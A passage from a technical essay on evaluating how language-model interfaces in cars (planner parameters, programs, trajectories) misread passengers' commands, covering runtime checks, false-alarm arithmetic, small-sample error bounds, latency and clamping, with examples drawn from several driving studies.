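4. Have someone who hasn't seen the verdict mark each output as correct or misread.
5. Count the misreadings, the misreadings that the check caught, and the correct outputs that it wrongly stopped. Time each command from the last spoken word until the output takes effect.

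Typed commands would be easier to collect, but the results would leave out errors caused by mishearing. The researchers should also set the marking rules before the final run, including how much slower counts as "a bit slower". Afroze and colleagues reviewed all 202 scenarios after a pilot, corrected the inconsistent ones and then changed nothing during the evaluation.

For planner parameters, the saved output is a single line, while for a program it should include both the text and the values the program computes. A driving model may produce hundreds of paths for one command, and a turn may show up only in the last few, so the researchers should count commands, not paths. If a check wrongly flags 5% of paths and examines ten paths a second for 20 seconds, it would raise about ten false alarms for every correct command. These would probably come in bursts, since successive paths are similar,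 so the researchers have to measure in the test how many commands are affected.

### Why three alarms in four can be wrong

The residual rate is the share of all commands that the system misreads and the check misses:

`residual rate = misread rate × (1 − share caught)`

In an invented case, the system misreads 20 of 1,000 commands. The check catches 80% of the misreadings and wrongly stops 5% of the correct outputs.

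| Output | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The residual rate is 2% × 0.2, or 0.4%, which accounts for the four misreadings the check lets through. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, flag a misreading. Correct outputs outnumber misread ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

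The best monitor in the tests by Yu and colleagues had almost the same two rates, yet 84% of its alarms were correct, because more than a quarter of the paths in that test did not match the written reasoning. If only 2% of the paths had been mismatched, about 23% of its alarms would have been correct. A published precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how common errors were in the test.

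The check can still be useful when only one alarm in four is correct. If the car asks the passenger only after an alarm, the passenger hears 65 questions instead of 1,000, and a quarter of them concern a real mistake instead of one in 50, which might keep people listening. But the car carries out the four missed commands without asking.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for checks of this kind. Safety gain is the hazard that the check removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. If every error counts the same, these correspond to the 16, the 4 and the 49 in the table. But the definitions also take into account how bad each error is. Most people would call a check poor if it caught 16 slightly wrong speeds but missed four turns into the wrong road,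 even though it had caught 80% of the misreadings.

False alarms can also do harm, for example by delaying a correct request to stop. In the roundabout tests in *Jev with Foresight*, the constant-speed predictions flagged slowing down as dangerous in 87% of decisions after a request to stop, and the car took 8.3 seconds to stop. With the language model's predictions, which never flagged it, the car took 2.2 seconds, and neither version had a collision.

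A developer can eliminate either kind of error by accepting enough of the other. Afroze and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in their test. The worst of the three would look like the best if a report counted only wrong executions. It gave general safety advice, and with it the model wrongly executed none of the 161 commands it should have held back but refused all 41 it should have carried out. Detailed rules cut the wrong refusals to 17 but raised wrong executions to six.

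Adding more checks may not solve the problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes tests of several kinds of monitor for vision-based landing. Used together, they correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. One kind performed well in the first experiment, but in another it added almost nothing to what a second kind already caught. The same could easily happen in a car, because two checks that use the same transcript will both miss a misheard word, and each will add its own false alarms.

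### What a small test can prove

Only 20 of the 1,000 invented commands were misread, so the 80% catch rate is based on 20 cases. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which needs a large sample. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that these error bars are usually too narrow for small tests and have zero width when every answer is right. They recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions.

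For 16 catches out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate is 58% to 92%. Even if the misread rate were exactly 2%, the check could let through about 1.6 to 8.3 misreadings per 1,000 commands.

Results with no failures at all are the easiest to overrate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, deal with this problem in small medical trials where no patient has had a particular side effect. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is:

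`upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)`

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. With 23 trials, the number of unsafe commands that Jev blocked without a miss, the limit is 12.2%. The formula also gives the number of trials needed to reach a target:

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 23 | 12.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 748 | 0.4% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show in this way that the residual rate is no higher than 0.4%, a developer would need 748 commands in a row without a missed misreading. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.4% would pass that test only about one time in 20, so the developer needs either a better system or a longer test that allows a few failures.

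Rewordings make a test look larger than it is. If the system can't find the white van, it will probably fail however the passenger asks to stop behind it. Suppose researchers write eight versions of each of 100 commands, and the system makes no mistakes. If all 800 trials were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.4%. If the eight versions always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the limit would be 3.0%. The actual limit is somewhere between these figures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods that treat related questions as groups, because the usual correction for grouping also fails on small tests.

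They also warn against pooling results from different kinds of task. A test with 300 commands may have only 30 about turning, and even if all 30 succeed, the true failure rate on turns could still be 9.5%.

An easier way to test the check is to plant errors. Researchers can take 300 correct outputs, swap left for right or raise a speed that should have been lowered, and count how many the check stops. They should also alter some transcripts to imitate speech recognition errors. This gives a much more precise estimate of the share of errors caught, but only for the kinds of error they planted. They still need real speech to measure the misread rate.

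A result also applies only to the system that the researchers tested. Guerin and colleagues point out that a monitor that works with one model may not work as well with another, or in different conditions. A carmaker that replaces the language model in a software update should run the test again.

### How long each output can wait

A car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels 75 metres during a 5-second check. Baumann and colleagues' on-board model took slightly more than 5 seconds to produce a single answer, before any separate check. How much the delay matters depends on how long the output stays in effect.

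Planner parameters and programs change rarely, so 5 seconds of checking is usually tolerable. A new target speed, for example, may apply for the rest of the journey. The main danger is that the traffic changes during the wait, so a program should look for a gap when it starts rather than rely on one that was there when the passenger spoke.

A driving model may replace its trajectory several times a second, which is too often for a slow check to assess each one. In Yu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the judges, typically took 3.75 seconds to assess a path. If the driving model produced ten paths a second, about 37 newer ones would arrive in that time, and the car would drive more than half of the original six-second path. So each path needs a fast check in ordinary code. A slower check can examine something that lasts longer, such as the manoeuvre label.

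| Output | What the car should do during the check | What it should do if time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Planner parameters | Keep the old settings | Keep them and tell the passenger |
| Program | Stay in its lane under the existing planner | Drop the request if the place for it has passed |
| Trajectory | Follow the last approved path while the road ahead is clear | Hand over to a simpler planner, or slow down |

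These defaults suit requests that can wait, unlike an urgent "stop".

A developer can calculate how much time the system has to process a request to turn. Suppose a passenger says "left here" 120 metres before a junction, with the car travelling at 15 metres per second. Braking gently to 5 metres per second, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 50 metres. That leaves 70 metres, or 4.7 seconds, for speech recognition, the language model and the check. With a 5-second check, the car would miss the turn even if speech recognition and the language model took no time.

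Simulations can hide the effect of delay. In the merging tests in *Jev with Foresight*, GPT-6-luna, a reasoning model, had the same predictions as Jev and collided in 0.6% of cases, compared with Jev's 2.4%, though the difference may be due to chance. GPT-6-luna took 2.2 seconds per decision when a decision was due every half second. The simulator paused during each decision, so the delay had no effect on the result, but a real car at 20 metres per second would have travelled 44 metres in that time.

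### What delay did to submitted paths in a real car

In DrivingBench, the car park test with the Toyota Corolla, Ramabadran and colleagues first let the models submit paths. A model could give waypoints in metres, draw a line on the camera image or describe a chain of curves. It planned the path from the last image it had received, and the car could keep moving while it planned.

In one development run, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning. The software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. This was a false alarm by the count described above, and the delay caused it. It would not have occurred in a test that freezes the scene until the model answers, so the test above should let the scene continue during planning for at least some of the commands.

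Ramabadran and colleagues tried moving the start of each path to the car's current position. This stopped the rejections but hid the delay. It could also move the turn, and a turn that starts 2.4 metres late may miss a narrow entrance. Paths also had to arrive without interruption. In a run with repeated 0.4-second delays, the controller had no valid path 2.7% of the time.

They eventually replaced paths with the commands described earlier, partly because the models judged distances in metres poorly from images. Each command sets a steering percentage, a speed and a duration after which the car brakes. A command now starts when the software accepts it and replaces the one before. Each reply to the model includes the time, and replies to image requests also give the image's age.

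The new interface made the delays visible but didn't remove them. The median time between a model's previous call to the software and its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. A car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 74 metres during Astra's delay and 333 metres during Fable's. Even at car park speeds, the car typically moved about 4 metres between Astra's last image and its next command.

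A check for stale outputs should measure how far the car has moved since the last image as well as how much time has passed, because time alone can be misleading. Grok 4.6 sent one command 17 seconds after its last image. By then the car had rolled 7.4 metres, and it then crossed a line of cones. Fable once used an image that was 55 seconds old, but the car had moved only 2.1 metres. On a public road, the check would also need to allow for other traffic, which moves even when the car doesn't.

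Stopping to wait also has drawbacks. In one attempt, Fable's car was moving only 15% of the time. The steering wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to make 90% of a requested change when the car started from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when it was already rolling. In traffic, a car that stops in its lane to wait for a language model would be a hazard.

This evidence from a real car is useful, but it comes mostly from the researchers' account of how they developed the interface. They ran one trial per model, with up to three attempts in the same conversation, and didn't compare the interfaces in a controlled experiment. The models also steered towards a fixed goal rather than carrying out a passenger's requests, so the results can't establish that steering percentages are better than paths for a system that produces new paths ten times a second.

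### Rejecting a request or changing it

When a model outputs a value the car can't execute, the software can reject it or clamp it, replacing it with the nearest permitted value. Ramabadran and colleagues switched from rejecting to clamping because repeated rejections wasted time.

Another problem with rejection is that, in the final interface, a rejected command leaves the previous one running. The software rejects only excessive speeds, so this is fairly safe in an empty car park. But if a passenger's interface worked the same way and the language model put "slow down and move right" into one message with an invalid lane number, rejecting the message would leave the car at its old speed. The software could instead slow the car and ask about the lane.

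Clamping keeps the car moving, but it silently changes the model's output. This is usually harmless for speed. If the model sets 70 where the limit is 60, the car drives at 60, as most passengers would expect. But clamping the steering can change where the car ends up. In DrivingBench, a full steering command was 180 degrees at the wheel, but the wheel reached a median of only 129, mainly because of the car's own limits, and the turning radius was about 16 metres. A car limited in this way would run wide if a passenger asked it to turn into an entrance that needed a radius of 10 metres, even if the model had interpreted the request correctly.

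A sensible rule is to clamp a value only if the result still does what the passenger asked. For example, the software can reduce an excessive speed and announce the new one. If a limit would make the car miss the entrance, the software should reject the turn before the car starts it, keep the car on its route and tell the passenger.

The test also has to account for clamping. If the researchers mark only the model's original output, they will count the request for the tight turn as correct. They should save both the requested value and the value the car will apply, and mark the second against what the passenger meant.

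## The same misread command through each interface, and how to choose

A mistake about units can pass through every interface. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) and the passenger says "slow down by five", meaning miles per hour. The right target is 12.8 metres per second (29 mph). But the driving software works in metres per second, and the language model interprets the five in the same unit. It sets a target of 10 metres per second (22 mph), so the car slows by 11 mph instead of five.

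### One mistake, three outputs

As planner parameters, the mistake is a single number:

`reference_speed: 15 → 10`

As a program, it could be a short function that Ma and colleagues publish as a simple example of LaMPilot code:

```
def decrease_speed_by_5():
    set_target_speed(get_target_speed() - 5)
```

The code contains no unit. LaMPilot's scene descriptions give speeds in metres per second, so the function presumably subtracts metres per second as well.

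As a trajectory, the mistake is in the spacing of the waypoints. If the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, these are the distances in metres between waypoints half a second apart:

| Time (s) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the passenger meant | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| What the model understood | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

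The two paths are identical for the first second. After three seconds they are 3.3 metres apart.

All three outputs pass a format check, and on a clear road they pass a safety check, because the car brakes gently to a legal speed. They also pass a check that the speed changes in the requested direction, since the passenger asked to go slower and the car slows down.

A check on the amount could make things worse. Suppose a monitor extracts "five" from the transcript and compares it with the change in target speed. It would pass the wrong output, which changes the target by five, and reject the correct one, which changes it by 2.2. The monitor needs a rule for units, such as assuming that a number spoken without a unit is in the dashboard's unit. It would be better still for the language model to output only "reduce speed, 5, no unit given" and leave the conversion to ordinary code.

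The LaMPilot function has a second problem that the right unit wouldn't fix. It subtracts from the target speed, which may differ from the actual speed. If the target is 20 and the car is doing 15 behind a lorry, the new target is 15 and the car doesn't slow down. If the passenger then repeats the command, the function subtracts again.

Before the car brakes, the passenger can notice the mistake only through a readback, and many readbacks would not reveal it. "Slowing down by five" repeats the ambiguous words, so the passenger would agree. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues publish eight descriptions of proposed changes, and none contains a speed or a unit. "Slowing to 10 metres per second" is exact, but few passengers could judge that speed. "Slowing from 34 to 22 miles per hour" makes the mistake obvious.

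In this direction the mistake is mostly a nuisance. If the passenger had said "speed up by five", the mistake would have set the target to 45 mph instead of 39, and a range check would have caught it on a road with a 40 mph limit.

### Three more misreadings

Suppose the passenger asks for the left lane and the model takes it as the right. This mistake can't appear in planner weights, because they can't express a lane change. In a program, it appears as a call to `get_right_lane`, and in a trajectory, as sideways positions with the wrong sign.

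A monitor that compares the sign of the path's sideways shift with the passenger's words also needs a minimum distance. *GridDriver* (2026) describes an on-board driving model tested on recorded scenes. Reversing a turn instruction shifted the three-second path towards the requested side, but instructions to make impossible turns also produced small sideways shifts. A monitor that counted any leftward movement as a left turn would therefore pass some paths that don't turn.

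With "Pass that one", the car can instead choose the wrong vehicle. Say there is a van ahead in the car's lane and a lorry in front of the van, and the passenger means the lorry. LaMPilot's overtaking program chooses its target with `detect_front_vehicle_in`, which presumably returns the nearest vehicle, the van. A reader can find that choice in the code but can't tell from it which vehicle the passenger was looking at. A trajectory past the van also looks like the start of a trajectory past both, so the mistake may not be visible until the car pulls in between them. The simplest check is to mark the chosen vehicle on a screen before the car moves out.

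Comparing the path with the model's written text may not catch a mistaken overtake. You et al. gave Alpamayo 1.5 the instruction "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck." The model's text described completing a pass, and the car passed the truck, so the text and the path agreed.

In the last misreading, the system undoes the wrong earlier command. A passenger asks for gentler cornering and later for a bigger gap to the car in front. They then say "drive normally again", meaning the cornering, but the system resets the gap instead.

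Even when it is clear which change to undo, a language model may not undo it exactly. In the system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, "you can drive normally" gave a speed weight of 2.89 when the passenger said it as a new request and 2.64 when they said it as a correction. The engineers' nominal value is 2.2. A passenger who says "again" expects the previous behaviour back, even though "normally" doesn't have to mean the engineers' defaults. Ordinary code can reliably restore the previous settings if it saves them before each change. The language model then only has to choose which change to undo, and the car can confirm the choice by asking, "Going back to the usual distance from the car in front?"

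| Misreading | Planner parameters | Program | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down by five" in the wrong unit | Convert the spoken number in ordinary code and compare it with the new target | Make the same comparison inside `set_target_speed` | Compare the speed at the end of the path, if the car isn't slowing for traffic |
| Left taken for right | Can't occur with weights and a speed, but the system must decline the request | Compare the spoken word with the function name | Compare the spoken word with the final lane or heading |
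| Wrong vehicle for "pass that one" | Can't occur with weights and a speed, but the system must decline the request | Show the passenger the selected vehicle | Show the path and the vehicles it passes, if it reaches far enough |
| "Drive normally again" undoes the wrong change | Name the change to the passenger, then restore the saved values | The same, if the software saved the values before the program ran | Name the earlier instruction that the software will stop applying |

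Of these checks, only the ones that show or name something to the passenger can also catch mishearing.

### Expressing more makes checking harder

Parameters avoid two of the four mistakes only because they can't express the requests. A program can express both requests, but someone has to check its conditions and order. A trajectory can represent almost any motion, so it is hard to tell which request it represents.

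A more expressive output also gives the model more chances to be wrong. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a model that predicts a manoeuvre label and then a path. The training data contained four different patterns when one speed label covered the next five seconds, and 221 when each second had its own label. Given the correct labels, the model produced paths closer to the human driver's with per-second labels than with a single one. That advantage disappeared when the model had to predict the labels itself, because it got the per-second labels wrong more often. The tests didn't involve passengers' commands, but the results are a good reason not to add detail to an interface just because the planner could use it.

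The case for parameters is that the existing planner still plans the path. A small model can also set the parameters if it is fine-tuned and given driving hints. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, Phi-3-mini did badly without this help, but with it the model followed the test instructions 45.1% more closely than the controller's default settings did.

Programs have the advantage that they can express a request with several steps and still be readable. Liu and colleagues argue that readable scripts let developers and outside auditors trace a decision from the model's reasoning to the car's action. Their planners also keep running at full speed while the language model prepares its next answer. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) similarly argues that people can read and edit a robot's program before it runs, whereas a decision inside a trained action network is hard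 to inspect or correct.

Code can also be more accurate than a list of positions. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (2023) tested a language model that controlled a robot arm either by writing code to compute the path or by writing out the positions as numbers. The two methods did about equally well on most tasks, but on intricate shapes, such as a circle or a five-pointed star, code succeeded 60% of the time and numbers 10%. The code always ran, while the software still couldn't read some of the number lists after three attempts at correction. This result applies to language models that write numbers as text, and is weak evidence about the many driving models that use a separate network for the path.

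### Does a model that sees the road misread less?

The best argument for trajectories is that the model works from camera images. LaMPilot's model gets a text description of the scene, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the description leaves out the white van, the model can't stop behind it. A model with camera images could see the van, and a design that rarely misreads a command needs a check less.

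Some results support this. *SimLingo* (2025) reports that its model drives well whether its directions come as GPS points or as language commands such as "turn right". In *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), one version of a trajectory model followed 95.45% of lane-change instructions and 93.16% of instructions to go faster, but only 69.24% of instructions to reach a particular speed, the kind of command closest to "slow down by five". The test scored predicted paths rather than completed drives.

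*Commit2Drive* (2026) adds that a model's path can be better than its stated decision. In a model called MindDrive, the stated speed decision matched the expert driver's in 33% of recorded frames, while the path matched in 71%. In ORION, the figures were 49% for the decision to give way and 80% for the path. A monitor that relied on these models' stated decisions would often reject good driving. However, the expert in these tests was not following a passenger's request.

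The evidence on passengers' requests is much less favourable. Trivedi and Greer gave four trajectory models the correct instruction for a scene, an unrelated one and one that contradicted it. Across 4,315 instructions, the average path error was similar in all three cases. They suggest the instruction may influence the path too weakly.

You et al. found the same weakness in Alpamayo 1.5. In their reconstructed streets, replacing an instruction with its opposite shifted the car by a median of only 0.15 metres. When the two instructions asked for different speeds, the actual speeds differed by a median of 0.21 km/h. Given "slow down by five", this model might carry on at 15 metres per second rather than choose the wrong speed. SimLingo reacted more, with a median difference of 3.51 km/h, and in one scene it kept to 3–7 km/h or 8–12 km/h as instructed.

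The argument could still hold for a future model, and the residual rate from the previous section shows how good that model would have to be. Suppose a program interface misreads 2% of commands and has a residual rate of 0.4%, as in that section's example. If checks on a trajectory catch only 20% of misreadings, the trajectory model can misread at most 0.5% of commands, a quarter as many, to do equally well. These percentages are invented, but a developer can replace them with measured ones.

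### The closest comparisons so far

No published study seems to have tested the same passengers' commands with all three interfaces in the same car or simulator, so any ranking rests on separate studies with different models and tasks. Cui and colleagues point out that language-guided driving systems have no standard output format.

You and colleagues come closest. Besides their six main models, they tested Senna, whose language model chose a speed label and a path label that fixed rules expanded into a trajectory. All seven systems received the same commands in the CARLA simulator:

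| System | Single instructions completed | Both opposite instructions completed | Both completed under looser criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senna, with labels | 12.24% | 0% | 3.65% |
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% | 18.23% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% | 30.73% |
| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% | 35.94% |

Senna, which uses labels, did not follow opposite instructions any better than the other systems. But the systems used different models, training data and cameras, so we can't tell from the table whether labels helped or hurt. Senna also ran without the planner its designers had built for it. None of the systems output planner parameters or a program.

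Zheng and colleagues controlled their comparison better. They trained the same language models to produce a path with different kinds of text before it, and measured how far the path was from the human driver's position after five seconds:

| Model size | No text | Free-form reasoning | Structured reasoning | Manoeuvre label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 4.02 m | 3.93 m | 3.88 m | 3.62 m |
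| 4 billion | 3.64 m | 3.57 m | 3.54 m | 3.49 m |
| 9 billion | 3.62 m | 3.52 m | 3.50 m | 3.49 m |

The label worked best for the smallest model, and about as well as reasoning for the largest. When the researchers gave the smallest model the correct label, its error fell from 3.62 to 2.47 metres, so choosing the right label matters a great deal. Adding a label to make the model easier to inspect doesn't necessarily make it drive worse, though these models weren't responding to passengers.

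Feakins and colleagues varied the language model but kept the interface the same. *Chain Of Interaction Benchmark (COIN)* (2026) compares programs, end-to-end models and two-level models, but on robot manipulation rather than driving. It notes that programs adapt poorly to changing conditions because the language model has no role after the initial plan, while end-to-end models struggle with long tasks.

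A fair comparison of the three outputs in cars would use the same vision-language model for each. Otherwise, a trajectory design could perform better only because its model had camera images while the others had a text description.

### Choosing by type of command

Until somebody runs that test, a sensible rule is to use the least expressive output that can hold the whole request. The choice then depends on the command:

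| Type of command | Output | Checks before the car acts |
|---|---|---|
| Style or speed: "drive more gently", "slow down by five" | Physical settings, such as a target speed or an acceleration limit | Range and direction of the change; unit conversion in ordinary code; a message with the new value and its unit; a saved copy of the old settings |
| Single manoeuvre: "move into the left lane" | A manoeuvre label | Comparison of the label with the transcript; a safety check; a readback if there is time; comparison of each new path with the label |
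| Several steps: "overtake the lorry, then come back into this lane" | A program that uses approved functions | A list of allowed functions; a time limit on every loop; a dry run; a readback of the steps in order |
| Something the passenger can see: "stop behind the white van" | A label or function call that includes the chosen object | The object marked on a screen; the passenger's confirmation; a check that a safe and legal stopping place exists; a new question if the car loses track of the object |

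A manoeuvre label is useful only if it controls the motion. *Commit2Drive* describes a test in which researchers replaced SimLingo's written commentary with a chosen decision and regenerated the path. The path followed the decision 32% of the time on average, with 67% for "accelerate" and 13% for "slow". A passenger who confirmed "slow" on a screen would usually have confirmed something the car wasn't going to do. A conventional planner that takes the label as a direct command avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues also note that a separate planner can enforce physical limits.

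Trajectory models have so far done very poorly on requests with several steps. A study by You et al. tested instructions to visit places in a given order, to use a second parking space if the first was occupied, and to return to a remembered place. The six main models completed none of them in 504 runs. A program can store the order and the remembered place explicitly, but nobody has tested programs on the same tasks.

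A command that refers to a visible object requires a model that can process images and an output that names the object. When You and colleagues asked Alpamayo 1.5 to park in space B204 or the neighbouring B205, it drove more than 160 metres each time and parked in neither. They suggest keeping an explicit record of the requested target and using it every time the car replans, but they haven't tested this. With such a record, the software could highlight the van it has chosen, whereas waypoints alone would show only the planned stopping point.

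A designer can apply the table in four steps:

1. Collect real commands from passengers and sort them by type. Many will belong to more than one, such as "slow down and let that one in".
2. Choose an output for each type, and check that it can hold every part of the request.
3. Work out whether the required checks can finish in time. If they can't, leave that type out and have the car tell the passenger that it can't do it.
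4. Measure the misread rate and the share caught separately for each type.

A car that supports several types needs software to sort each command, and that software can make mistakes too. If it treats "slow down and let that one in" as a simple speed change, the car slows down and passes every check on its speed, but ignores the request to let the other vehicle in. The readback should cover the whole request. Hearing "Slowing to 25 miles per hour" would at least give the passenger a chance to notice that it leaves out the other vehicle.

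If a supplier offers only a model that turns words directly into a trajectory, the buyer should ask for results from paired tests like those by You and colleagues, as well as a driving score.
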